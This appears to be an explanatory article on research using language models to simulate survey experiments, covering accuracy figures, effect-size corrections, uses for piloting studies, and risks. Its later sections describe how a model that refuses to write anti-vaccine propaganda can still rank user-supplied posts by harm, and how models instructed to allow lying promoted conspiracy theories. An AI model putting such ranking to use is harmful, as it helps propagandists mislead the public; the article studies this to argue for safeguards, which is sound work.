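# Luke Hewitt on the uses and risks of experiments simulated with language models

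## How a language model can simulate an experiment, and how well it did on 70 US studies

In a simulated experiment, a large language model (LLM) takes the place of real participants by estimating how people described to it would respond to each condition. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write. Earlier research mostly checked whether LLMs could reproduce people's survey answers. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer instead studied whether an LLM can predict the results of experiments, which measure how far a message moves people from the answer they would otherwise have given. A model might reproduce the gap between Democrats and Republicans on gun control and still be unable to predict whether a particular paragraph about gun control would shift either group.

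Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 American experiments for their August 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) revised and enlarged that work as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which the journal Nature published in July 2026.

Hewitt measures what changes people's beliefs and attitudes. He is a senior research fellow at the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, and he applies his research to public health communication, advocacy, social science methods and AI safety (Stanford PACS, *Luke Hewitt*). He also co-founded and directs Rhetorical, a research collective that helps public communication campaigns test their messages by experiment. His doctoral thesis at MIT included a very large meta-analysis of randomized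 trials of political advertisements. More recently, he worked with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which measured how persuasive 19 LLMs were on political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants.

### From a prompt to a predicted effect

In a randomized survey experiment, researchers recruit a sample, randomly assign who reads which text, and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the texts. The treatment effect is the difference in average response between people shown a message or other treatment and people in a comparison group. It is measured in percentage points (pp) of the response scale or of respondents. If support for a policy averages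 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who read a message, and 50 among people who read nothing, the effect is 4 pp.

Hewitt and his co-authors ran the same design with GPT-4 in place of human participants. Each prompt contained a demographic profile of a hypothetical American, the text that real participants in one condition had read, and the outcome question with its answer scale. GPT-4 then estimated the answer such a person would give. The researchers repeated this over many profiles and every condition. They also varied the wording of the instructions, because small changes in phrasing can arbitrarily shift an LLM's answer, and averaging over many wordings cancels some of that. They then averaged the simulated answers within each condition and subtracted one average from another. They used this difference as the prediction, rather than asking GPT-4 which text would work better.

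An invented case shows the arithmetic. A county wants residents to support a tax for repairing bridges, and it has two candidate messages, one about safety and one about local jobs. The outcome is support on a scale from 0 to 100. With only three profiles, the simulated answers might be these:

| Profile | No message | Safety message | Jobs message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 34, Democrat, college degree | 62 | 70 | 66 |
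| Man, 58, Republican, high school | 38 | 48 | 46 |
| Man, 45, independent, some college | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| **Average** | **50** | **58** | **55** |

The predicted effects are 8 pp for the safety message and 5 pp for the jobs message. Suppose the county then surveys real residents and measures effects of 4 pp and 2.5 pp, respectively. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of both effects and which message worked better, but its predicted effects were twice as large as the measured ones.

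A correlation would not register that last error. The correlation (r) measures how closely predicted and measured effects rise and fall together, from -1 to 1, and the formula is

r = covariance(predicted, measured) / (SD of predicted × SD of measured)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Dividing by the two spreads removes the scale. Double every prediction and r stays exactly where it was, so a set of forecasts that are all twice too large can still reach a perfect 1. This is worth keeping in mind for everything below, since GPT-4's predictions really were about twice too large on average, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the Nature paper.

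### The archive

Of the 70 experiments, 50 came from TESS (Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences), a programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. The other 20 came from a replication project, which reran earlier experiments to check their results. All 70 used nationally representative US samples and were preregistered, meaning the researchers put their plans on record before collecting data.

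The choice of studies makes the test much more credible. Journals favour striking results, so an archive drawn from journals alone would have too many large effects and too few studies that found no effect, and a forecaster that always guessed "it works" would look better than it should. An archive drawn from a funding programme and a replication project has less of this problem. But this archive is quite narrow, so the accuracy figures describe one country's survey experiments, in which participants mostly read something and then answer questions about it.

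The main archive has 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants in the preprint, and 469 effects and 119,330 participants in the Nature version, from the same number of experiments. The Nature version averages about 1,700 people and between six and seven effects per experiment. It also enlarges a second archive, of megastudies (single large experiments that test many interventions aimed at the same outcome), where the correlations were lower. The correlations reported below for the main archive come from the 2024 preprint.

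### How close the predictions came

Across the 476 effects, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the experimental results, which is high for a model that had no training on this task. After rescaling, the predictions could account for about 72% (r²) of the variation in the measured effects.

It probably understates the match a little. The human results contain errors of their own: with a few hundred people in each condition, running the same experiment again could easily move an effect by a point or two, so even a flawless forecaster would fall short of r = 1. The adjusted correlation, which the paper writes r-adj, corrects for this sampling error, and it came to 0.91. In its textbook form the correction is

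r-adj = r / √(reliability)

where the reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between them and not the luck of the sample. Put 0.85 and 0.91 into that formula and the reliability comes out at about 0.87. The experiments were large enough to measure their effects fairly well, in other words, and the correction is a modest one. The case for GPT-4's accuracy does not hang on it.

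A second, more intuitive measure is how often GPT-4 predicted the direction of a difference between conditions correctly. It did so for 90% of the differences that were statistically significant in the human data, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because this measure excludes contrasts for which the experiment found no clear difference, it provides little information about false alarms, where a simulation predicts an effect but the real one is close to zero.

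The 0.85 correlation pools effects from 70 experiments on quite different subjects, so a forecaster can get a high correlation by knowing which experiments have large effects and which have small ones. Telling a heavy-handed treatment from a subtle change of wording is useful, but a campaign choosing among five similar messages needs to rank them correctly within a single experiment, and the pooled correlation doesn't show whether a model can do that.

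How impressive 0.85 is depends on how predictable the experiments were. To gauge that, the researchers collected forecasts from 2,659 laypeople and averaged them. The averaged forecasts reached r = 0.79. This is a demanding comparison, because individual guesses err in different directions and averaging cancels much of the error.

So a crowd of people with no special training did nearly as well as GPT-4. I think people too often forget this when they consider the headline figure. Pooled common sense could predict much of what these experiments found, which is perhaps unsurprising, since they tested how ordinary Americans react to things they read.

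 GPT-4's advantage over such a crowd lies mainly in cost and speed.

In the 2024 version, the four wrote of GPT-4 "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters, but in the 2026 version Ashokkumar and colleagues wrote that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The later wording better fits the gap of 0.06. Bickley also notes the Nature version's finding that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts together were more accurate than either alone. This matters more in practice than whether GPT-4 or the humans were more accurate. Averaging two forecasters helps most when they make different errors, so GPT-4 was probably not just reproducing the crowd's guesses.

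The Stanford group hosts a public demo of the method. To keep costs down, the demo runs GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, whereas the 0.85 result came from GPT-4.

### Could GPT-4 have remembered the answers?

One objection is that GPT-4's training text, which included a great deal of academic writing, may have contained papers reporting some of the 70 experiments. Its predictions for those experiments might then be closer to recall. Recall would not help a researcher planning a new experiment, which has no results yet.

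An LLM's training data stops at a known date, and many of the studies in the archive came out later, so Hewitt and colleagues could test whether memory explained the accuracy. If it did, the correlation should have been high for studies published by that date and much lower for the rest. Instead, it was higher for the unpublished studies (r = 0.90) than for the published ones (r = 0.74). The Nature version again reports high correlations for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the cutoff. Public posting matters because results often circulate as working papers long before a journal publishes them.

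The higher correlation for unpublished studies doesn't show that GPT-4 predicts new material better, because correlations also depend on how widely the real effects vary. Suppose that rescaled predictions typically miss by 3 pp in two groups of studies. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 6 pp in one group and 4 pp in the other, r will be about 0.87 in the first and 0.66 in the second. A similar difference between the published and unpublished studies could explain the gap. The more important result is that the correlation did not drop sharply for studies GPT-4 could not have recalled.

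That rules out memory of the particular results as the main source of GPT-4's accuracy, but the model may still have learned from similar research. Training on decades of papers about party loyalty or the framing of news stories gives a model a good basis for predicting new experiments on those subjects, much as experience does for a researcher. This is legitimate forecasting, but it is some reason to expect worse predictions for a treatment unlike anything in the earlier literature. Experiments also often wait years for publication, so a study published after the training cutoff may have questioned people well before it, in a political climate that the training data covered. Predicting how people will react to events after the cutoff is a harder test.

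### After GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was an old model by the time the Nature version appeared. Its age is less of a problem for the findings than the fact that a company owns it. Bickley points out that a company can change or retire a proprietary model without notice, which would leave other researchers unable to repeat the work. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore also tested prominent open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can keep a copy and run it unchanged. The correlations remained high, which suggests that the accuracy was not peculiar to one company's product and means that other groups can check the method.

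All of these tests used models as their developers had released them. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for this task, which means they continued training existing models on a narrower body of data. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments. Their strongest model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, is a modestly sized open-weight model. On studies absent from the fine-tuning data, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before fine-tuning.

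That percentage is not comparable with the correlations above, because Kolluri and colleagues scored how well the model reproduced the distribution of people's answers, and a treatment effect is a difference between two such distributions. In the bridge example, a model could learn that real residents' answers cluster at 0, 50 and 100. This would improve its match in all three conditions, but it might not help the model predict how much the safety message adds. The gain was larger, 71%, when the fine-tuning data included some conditions of a study and the model had to predict the others. This is similar to the situation of a researcher who has already tested some versions of a message and wants a first guess about others.

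## Using simulations to pilot studies and choose interventions

Hewitt thinks simulated experiments are already useful in some cases (Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). If he were designing a study to shift attitudes about climate after a news event, or to raise public trust in vaccines, he would "definitely first simulate that experiment in an LLM" and use the output to inform his judgement. He also thinks that trust in the model matters less when researchers use it only to help select experimental conditions or word a survey question.

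When researchers use a simulation only to decide what to test, real participants still answer the questions, so a poor suggestion from the model wastes part of the budget but cannot become a finding. It can also keep a good idea out of the study, and nobody would find out. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid inference about human behaviour. Choosing what to test does not require that inference.

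Hewitt and his three co-authors together propose a wider set of uses, which need different kinds of accuracy:

| Use | What the model has to get right | Do people still take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening ideas for a study | Roughly which treatments do more | Yes |
| Setting a sample size | How large the effect is | Yes |
| Flagging published studies to replicate | The size, closely enough for an odd result to stand out | Yes, in the replication |
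| Shortlisting public messages in an emergency | The order of the messages, on a new subject | Only if there is time |
| Sparing people harmful material | Direction and order, often size too | Fewer, or none |

Researchers could compare published effects with a model's predictions and replicate the studies where the two are far apart. But if the training text included a paper, the prediction may just repeat the published result, making a false finding look well supported. Emergencies pose the opposite problem, because officials choosing among messages about a new disease need predictions on a subject that the training text barely covers.

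For the Nature version, the four researchers surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use LLM predictions and what risks they saw. The researchers also used their archives to assess the use of these predictions for piloting studies, choosing interventions, and identifying effects that need replication. The survey helps show which uses are worth testing, but it is not evidence that the predictions are good enough.

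### Why a good ranking can come with bad sizes

Researchers can choose between messages if they know which will have the larger effect, but to plan a sample they need to know how large the effect will be. GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Its raw predictions were typically off by 10.9 pp. Multiplying them all by 0.56 cut that error to 5.3 pp without changing the order of the messages. The averaged forecasts of laypeople were off by 6.0 pp, and GPT-4's and laypeople's forecasts combined were off by 4.7 pp.

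A simulation can rank messages correctly even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. Suppose a model overestimates how easily residents are persuaded, and this adds 3 percentage points to the predicted effect of every message. The error cancels out when the county compares one message with another. This is why, as Bickley warns, a tool may pick the better of two messages and still be unreliable on whether the difference is tiny or transformative.

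A wrong size does the most damage when a researcher plans a sample. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 × (SD of answers / effect)²

In the invented bridge example, the simulation predicted an effect of 8 pp for the safety message, but the real effect was 4 pp. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 25 pp, a county relying on the prediction would recruit about 150 people per group, when it needs about 610. With 150 per group, the study would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the real effect. Rescaling the prediction by 0.56 gives 4.5 pp and about 490 people per group, which is much closer to the number needed.

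But 0.56 is only right on average, and an individual rescaled prediction is typically off by 5.3 percentage points (pp). A researcher who sees a prediction of 4.5 pp can't exclude an effect of zero. It would be safer to plan for the smallest effect worth detecting and use the simulation to check whether an effect that large is realistic.

Like GPT-4, human forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average in Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt's 2025 study of 100 forecasting projects, although their forecasts still predicted which effects would be larger. A researcher who relies on a hunch instead of a simulation therefore doesn't avoid the bias. GPT-4 may overestimate effects partly because it processes every word of a message, while many survey participants skim.

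The right multiplier also changes with the task. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on news headlines in an archive of thousands of headline tests from the website Upworthy. The effect in the raw predictions was only 39% as large as the effect measured in humans, so the correct multiplier was about 2.6, and multiplying by 0.56 would have increased the error. Stanford's *Experimental Results Forecaster*, the public demo of the simulation method, runs on the same small model, so a correction worked out for GPT-4 may not suit its output.

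Newer models predict effect sizes more accurately. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave LLMs economists' preregistered study plans, almost all for randomized trials, and compared the models' forecasts with results released after their training cutoffs. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the line of best fit had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean that the sizes were right on average. The comparable figure for GPT-4 is the multiplier of 0.56. Over 862 forecasts from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers.

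Some of that improvement may come from the method rather than the models. Vivalt asked models to predict the effect directly, with a range of uncertainty, instead of simulating participants one at a time. The ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained about that share, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. Hewitt had told Miller that without such measures of uncertainty, people might trust a model too little in some cases and too much in others. A range is also far more useful than a single number for setting a sample size. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study protocol was longer, which is a reason to write out the full design before asking for a prediction.

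A researcher with no human results cannot calculate a multiplier, and might instead judge a simulation by how lifelike its answers are. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tests this approach. The researchers selected prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had received no treatment, which may be the only human data available before an experiment. The selected prompts brought the simulated answers closer to individual people's answers but moved the predicted treatment effects further from the measured ones.

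### How many participants a prediction is worth

Hewitt and his co-authors also express GPT-4's accuracy as a number of participants, claiming that its rescaled predictions are about as accurate as an experiment with a third of the usual sample. Sampling error puts a typical experiment's estimate about 3.1 pp away from the true effect. That error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so an experiment with a share s of the usual participants would be off by 3.1/√s. Setting this equal to GPT-4's error of 5.3 pp gives

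s = (3.1 / 5.3)² = 0.34

The answer depends on whether the 5.3 pp includes sampling error, which is in the human results rather than in GPT-4's predictions. If the 5.3 pp is the plain gap between predictions and measured effects, removing the sampling error leaves √(5.3² − 3.1²) = 4.3 pp, and the share rises to 0.52, or about half a sample. If the 5.3 pp already excludes sampling error, a third is correct. The archive's experiments averaged at least 1,500 participants, so even a third of a sample is equivalent to at least 500 people.

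This doesn't mean that GPT-4 supplies 500 free participants. Adding people to a survey makes it more accurate because their individual quirks average out, but simulating ten times as many profiles only gives a more precise estimate of what GPT-4 predicts, including its mistakes.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the equivalent sample size, which is the amount of data from one domain that an ordinary prediction algorithm would need to match the LLM's accuracy. Like that measure, the third-of-a-sample figure applies only to the domain it was estimated in. It is an average over American survey experiments, and a prediction about gym attendance might be worth far fewer participants.

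### Megastudies: choosing among similar interventions

Most practical choices are between similar options, so the megastudies are a better guide than the 70 experiments. The 2024 preprint had nine megastudies with 346 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the results at r = 0.47 for megastudies run as surveys and at r = 0.27 for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. The Nature version has 15 megastudies with 606 effects.

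Interventions are harder to rank when their effects are similar. Specialists design every intervention in a megastudy to work, and many of the effects may differ by only a percentage point or two. An error of 2 pp hardly affects the ranking when effects range from 0 to 20 pp, but it can change the order when they range from 1 to 4 pp. The human results are also less certain at that scale, and the top intervention may have come first by chance.

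Large studies are not always hard to predict, though. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and only 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. Because correlations vary this much, a figure for one set of effects may not hold for another.

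GPT-4's correlations on the megastudies are low, but experts, the usual alternative, did no better. Six of the nine megastudies in the preprint included expert forecasts, and on those six GPT-4 reached r = 0.37, compared with 0.25 for the experts. The Nature version, which uses a larger set, describes GPT-4 as comparable to pooled experts, so its lead in the preprint is probably not reliable. Matching experts is still useful to a health department that has no panel of them to consult.

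Predictions can fail at more steps in field experiments than in survey experiments. Survey participants usually answer a question minutes after reading a message. In the field, people have to notice a text message, remember it and act on it days later, and a prompt can include little about what happens to them in the meantime.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) set an easier task in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* and report what looks like a much better result, 78% accuracy on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, read a description of each experiment and had to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse, and a claim that there was no relationship. Guessing would score 33%, or closer to 50% for a model that had learned that journals rarely report null results. The test also ignored the size of effects,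 so "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income". Knowing the direction of an effect helps screen out ideas that would backfire, but it doesn't help a campaign choose among ten messages that all work a little.

Chen and colleagues asked the models each question 20 times. The models were right on nearly every attempt for 71% of the conclusions and wrong on nearly every attempt for 18%, so a researcher can't spot a bad prediction by asking again to see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues link the failures to subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. However, in their most accurate set-up, the labels for subject and tone explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, so a study's topic is little help in predicting whether the models will be wrong.

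### What a modest correlation is worth

An illustration shows what these correlations mean for someone making a choice. A health agency has ten messages, and their true effects vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 pp. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will be about 1.54 pp better than the average one. An agency that picks the message with the highest predicted effect can expect to gain

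gain = 1.54 × r-adj × 1 pp

over a random pick. The adjusted correlation belongs in this formula because the agency cares about the true effects, and not about matching a survey that contains sampling error.

| How the agency picks one message | Expected gain over a random pick |
|---|---|
| Predictions with r-adj = 0.33 | 0.51 pp |
| Predictions with r-adj = 0.61 | 0.94 pp |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.54 pp |

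The value of 0.61 roughly matches the survey megastudies after correction for sampling error, and 0.33 roughly matches the field experiments. Even the weaker predictions capture a third of the possible gain, and they cost almost nothing to produce.

The value of a half-point gain in persuasion depends on how many people see the message, since it amounts to 5,000 people in an audience of a million but only 5 in an audience of a thousand. Hewitt's meta-analysis of political advertising, with David Broockman, Alexander Coppock and others, covered 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were, and common theories of persuasion were of limited help in predicting which would do better. Testing on real people therefore had value, but mostly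 for campaigns rich enough to show the winning advertisement widely. Simulation lowers the cost of testing for every campaign, but small campaigns still can't afford to reach a large audience.

Simulation and human testing also work well in sequence. Suppose the health agency can test only three of its ten messages, in a survey large enough to identify the best of the three. If it picks the three at random, it can expect the best one's effect to be about 0.85 pp above the average message's. If it tests the three with the highest predicted effects, it can expect a gain of about 1.2 pp with the less accurate predictions and 1.4 pp with the more accurate ones. The quality of the predictions matters less here than when the agency relies on the model alone, because the survey corrects some of the model's mistakes.

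## Picking out the most harmful messages: the vaccine post test

The method a health agency could use to find its best vaccine message would also help someone who wanted fewer people to get vaccinated. Hewitt and his three co-authors warned of this in their 2024 preprint. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model that can rank helpful messages can rank harmful ones, because both tasks come down to estimating how people would answer a question after reading a text.
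2. A model that refuses to write propaganda may still rank it, because the user supplies the text.
3. Ranking is cheap enough that Stanford can offer a version of the method to the public.
4. Safeguards that only stop models from writing harmful content are therefore not enough.

The first two steps could have been false. Developers train models to avoid harmful material, and that training might make a model refuse to simulate people's reactions to it, or distort its estimates of them. The four researchers therefore tested this on real posts.

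### GPT-4's predictions for the vaccine posts

The human data came from a 2024 study in Science by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. In randomized experiments, they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories, some from mainstream outlets and some already known to be misinformation. They measured how each headline changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

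Hewitt and his co-authors compared GPT-4's predictions for vaccine-related Facebook posts with the effects measured in that research. The correlation was r = 0.49, or 0.96 after adjustment for sampling error. The five posts that GPT-4 predicted would be most harmful lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points among the human participants. The predictions did not use the survey results, so chance did not inflate this figure, as it would have if the researchers had picked the five posts with the worst measured effects.

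These are the 2024 figures. The Nature version keeps the test and treats misuse and bias as the method's two main risks. Like the four authors, Bickley concludes from the test that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set.

### How far to trust the 0.96

Correcting for sampling error made little difference in the main archive, but here it nearly doubled the correlation. Running the correction formula backwards gives the reliability of the human estimates:

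reliability = (r / r-adj)² = (0.49 / 0.96)² = 0.26

So only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects reflected real differences between posts. The rest was sampling error, as one would expect when researchers spread their participants over many headlines with small effects.

With a reliability this low, a small error in estimating it changes the adjusted correlation a lot. The adjusted correlation would be 0.83 if the reliability were 0.35, and an impossible 1.10 if it were 0.20. The unadjusted correlation of 0.49 is also uncertain. Even if the comparison covered all 130 stories, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.61, and the adjusted figure from 0.68 to beyond 1. GPT-4's ranking was probably good, but these data can't show that it was nearly perfect.

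The noise in the human data also makes the paper's warning more serious. With a reliability of 0.26, the survey's estimates correlate with the posts' true effects at only √0.26 = 0.51. GPT-4's ranking would be more accurate than that, even at the bottom of the range above. Someone who paid for the survey and picked posts by its results might therefore have chosen less harmful ones than someone who only asked GPT-4.

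### Would a person choosing by eye do as well?

Judging the 2.77 pp drop requires comparing it with the effect of an ordinary anti-vaccine post. Posts containing false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by 1.5 pp on average, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Someone who picked false posts at random could therefore expect more than half the effect of the five posts GPT-4 picked. The average effect of all the stories, which included ordinary news, is probably smaller.

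A person choosing posts by eye should do better than chance. Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, reports that Allen and her co-authors had a separate group of people rate the headlines on various attributes. Headlines suggesting that vaccines could harm people's health most reliably lowered intentions to get vaccinated, whether or not the suggestion had any basis. A propagandist who chose the most frightening headlines would be using the same cue, and much of GPT-4's success may have come from it. To measure what GPT-4 adds, researchers would need to have people pick five posts from the same set. Laypeople's pooled forecasts came close to GPT-4's in the main archive, but a propagandist working alone would not have other people's forecasts to average.

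Allen and her co-authors also found that the number of people who saw a story mattered far more than how persuasive it was. They used their survey results to estimate the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021:

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Vaccine-sceptical links that they did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
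| Effect when someone saw one | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated effect per US Facebook user | −0.05 pp | −2.28 pp |

More than 50 million people saw a single Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. That was over six times the views of all the flagged links combined. So for most propagandists, finding an audience is a bigger problem than finding the right post, and ranking posts doesn't help them find an audience.

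But the Tribune story also shows how someone could do harm without writing anything. It was a real news report, so fact-checkers had no false claim to flag. A person who wanted to discourage vaccination could collect true but alarming stories, use a model to find the most damaging, and promote those. A model's refusal to write propaganda wouldn't prevent this, because the person wouldn't need it to write any. The dual-use argument is most convincing here, because it is harder to judge which of a thousand accurate stories will mislead people most than to spot the most lurid lie.

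### Testing on real people instead

A propagandist with an advertising budget can already test posts on the public. This is a serious objection to the warning that language models could be used to pick out the most harmful messages, because an advertising test measures what people do, whereas model predictions stand in for human results "only by assumption, not by design", as Spotify puts it.

However, advertising tests mostly measure clicks, and people may click on a story that doesn't change their minds. To find out whether a post changes people's intention to get vaccinated, the propagandist has to ask them. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 pp, as in the invented bridge example, then by the sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 1 pp between two posts takes nearly 10,000 people per post. For 130 posts, that is about 1.3 million answers. A simulation could cut the list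 to a handful before any human test.

Simulation is also faster, which matters when a rumour is useful for only a few days, and more discreet. Platforms review advertisements, and the public can report them. A simulation on a company's model leaves no public trace, though the company may have records of it. If the model runs on the user's own computer, there may be no record that anyone else can see.

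So simulation would probably help people who already have an audience but little money for research, such as someone who runs a popular account or a network of fake accounts. A government with a large propaganda budget can pay to test messages on people, and someone with neither money nor followers gains little from knowing which post works best.

Simulations may also be poor at predicting whether a post will spread. Choi and Youn (2026) compared LLM-generated responses to misinformation with human ones and found only a modest correlation. The simulated respondents' willingness to share a claim depended too closely on whether they believed it, and the models largely ignored people's social networks. A post that does well in a simulation because it is convincing may therefore not spread among real people.

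### What picking the best reply adds in practice

In the persuasion experiments that Hewitt worked on, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much it helps to pick messages by their predicted effect. LLMs tried to change the political opinions of British adults in conversation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

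With two open-weight models, this made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 percentage points to 9, matching or exceeding that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training the models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no clear gain. Someone with a small model and a good way of ranking its output could therefore match a much more expensive system.

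The gain averaged only 0.63 percentage points for models that companies had already trained for conversation, and there was no gain in one of the two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more consistent replies, which left less variation to select from, as in the megastudies.

This is good evidence that ranking can make persuasion more effective, but the predictor was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations. GPT-4 ranked the vaccine posts without any such training. A malicious user would need a lot of human data to copy the experiment, and could get a similar gain in simpler ways. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence made them 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A propagandist might gain more from replacing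 posts with a chatbot than from choosing better posts.

The political issues in that experiment were mostly ordinary matters of debate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on more harmful subjects in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. With their standard safeguards in place, several leading models whose instructions allowed lying substantially raised belief in the theories. People trusted AI more after a model argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it.

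Some of the results were more encouraging. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy also barely changed what they wrote in mock social media posts. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

This complicates the dual-use argument, which assumes that safeguards on writing work and that ranking gets around them. With many models, a malicious user could have the model write a large number of messages and then rank them. Developers can make a model refuse to argue for conspiracies much more consistently, as with GPT-5.2, but a request to simulate a survey is much harder to recognize as harmful than a request to argue for a conspiracy.

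### Evidence of real misuse

Known influence campaigns have used LLMs mainly to produce content. In October 2026, The Record reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators published under the names of seven invented journalists, and their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. None of the reported activities involved simulating an audience to find the most effective message.

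This is weak evidence that nobody does it. A company can study only the accounts on its own service, and a request for simulated survey answers looks much like market research. Investigators can trace fake articles once they appear in public, but a ranking stays with the person who made it. Still, the warning is based on what GPT-4 could do in a test, not on a known case of harm.

### Second-order guardrails

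Hewitt and his co-authors distinguish first-order guardrails, which stop a model from writing harmful content when asked, from second-order guardrails, which would stop it from simulating experiments on harmful treatments. They propose that developers add second-order guardrails, with exemptions for research and content moderation. They told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings three months before releasing the preprint.

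The exemptions are necessary because people trying to limit harm need the same predictions as people trying to cause it. Allen argues that moderators who look for the most obviously false posts may miss those that do the most damage overall. A moderator could instead multiply each post's predicted effect by its number of views and review the posts with the highest results first. A health department might use a similar ranking to decide which rumour to answer. These requests could be worded exactly like a propagandist's, because the difference lies in how the person uses the predictions.

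Even a good filter would therefore block many legitimate users. If 50 researchers, moderators and health workers wanted such a simulation for every propagandist who did, a filter that stopped 90% of the propagandists and only 10% of the others would block more than five legitimate users for every propagandist it stopped. A developer could avoid guessing at motives by allowing these simulations only on verified accounts, but that would favour large institutions over small charities and independent researchers.

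A safeguard would also be technically difficult to build, because the model only estimates individual people's answers, none of which is harmful by itself. The safeguard would have to recognize the pattern across many requests. Bans on influence operations can cover ranking messages as well as writing them, because the bans depend on the user's purpose, but the company has to discover that purpose first. Bickley wants protections that go further than the authors' proposal and also cover the use of AI to optimize or target harmful persuasion. In July 2026, two years after the authors notified the companies, he was still describing these protections as something systems "may also need".

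No company can enforce any of this on open-weight models, which already predict experimental results well and run without the developer's supervision. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned one with only about 14 billion parameters to make such predictions. Second-order guardrails on commercial models would still deter casual users, and they might prompt a company to look more closely at a suspicious account. Social media platforms are better placed to act against a determined user, because a harmful post has to appear there before it can persuade anyone, whichever model helped to choose it.

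## Bias, untested settings and the need for human data

A model can predict the average American's response well and still misjudge some groups, so for the 2024 preprint Hewitt and his co-authors repeated their main comparison within separate groups of participants. The adjusted correlations between predicted and measured effects were between 0.85 and 0.90 for women, men, Black participants, white participants, Democrats and Republicans. In the Nature version, accuracy was again broadly good across groups, but Bickley notes some differences, with higher accuracy for white and Republican samples.

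These figures are weak evidence that the method is unbiased, because most treatments had similar effects on different groups. Only 6.3% of the effects varied significantly by gender, 7.2% by ethnicity and 15.4% by party. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% would appear to vary by chance, so there were few real gender or ethnic differences for GPT-4 to miss. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) also found that, with some exceptions, treatments had much the same effect on everyone, based on 27 pairs of original studies and replications with 101,745 individual responses.

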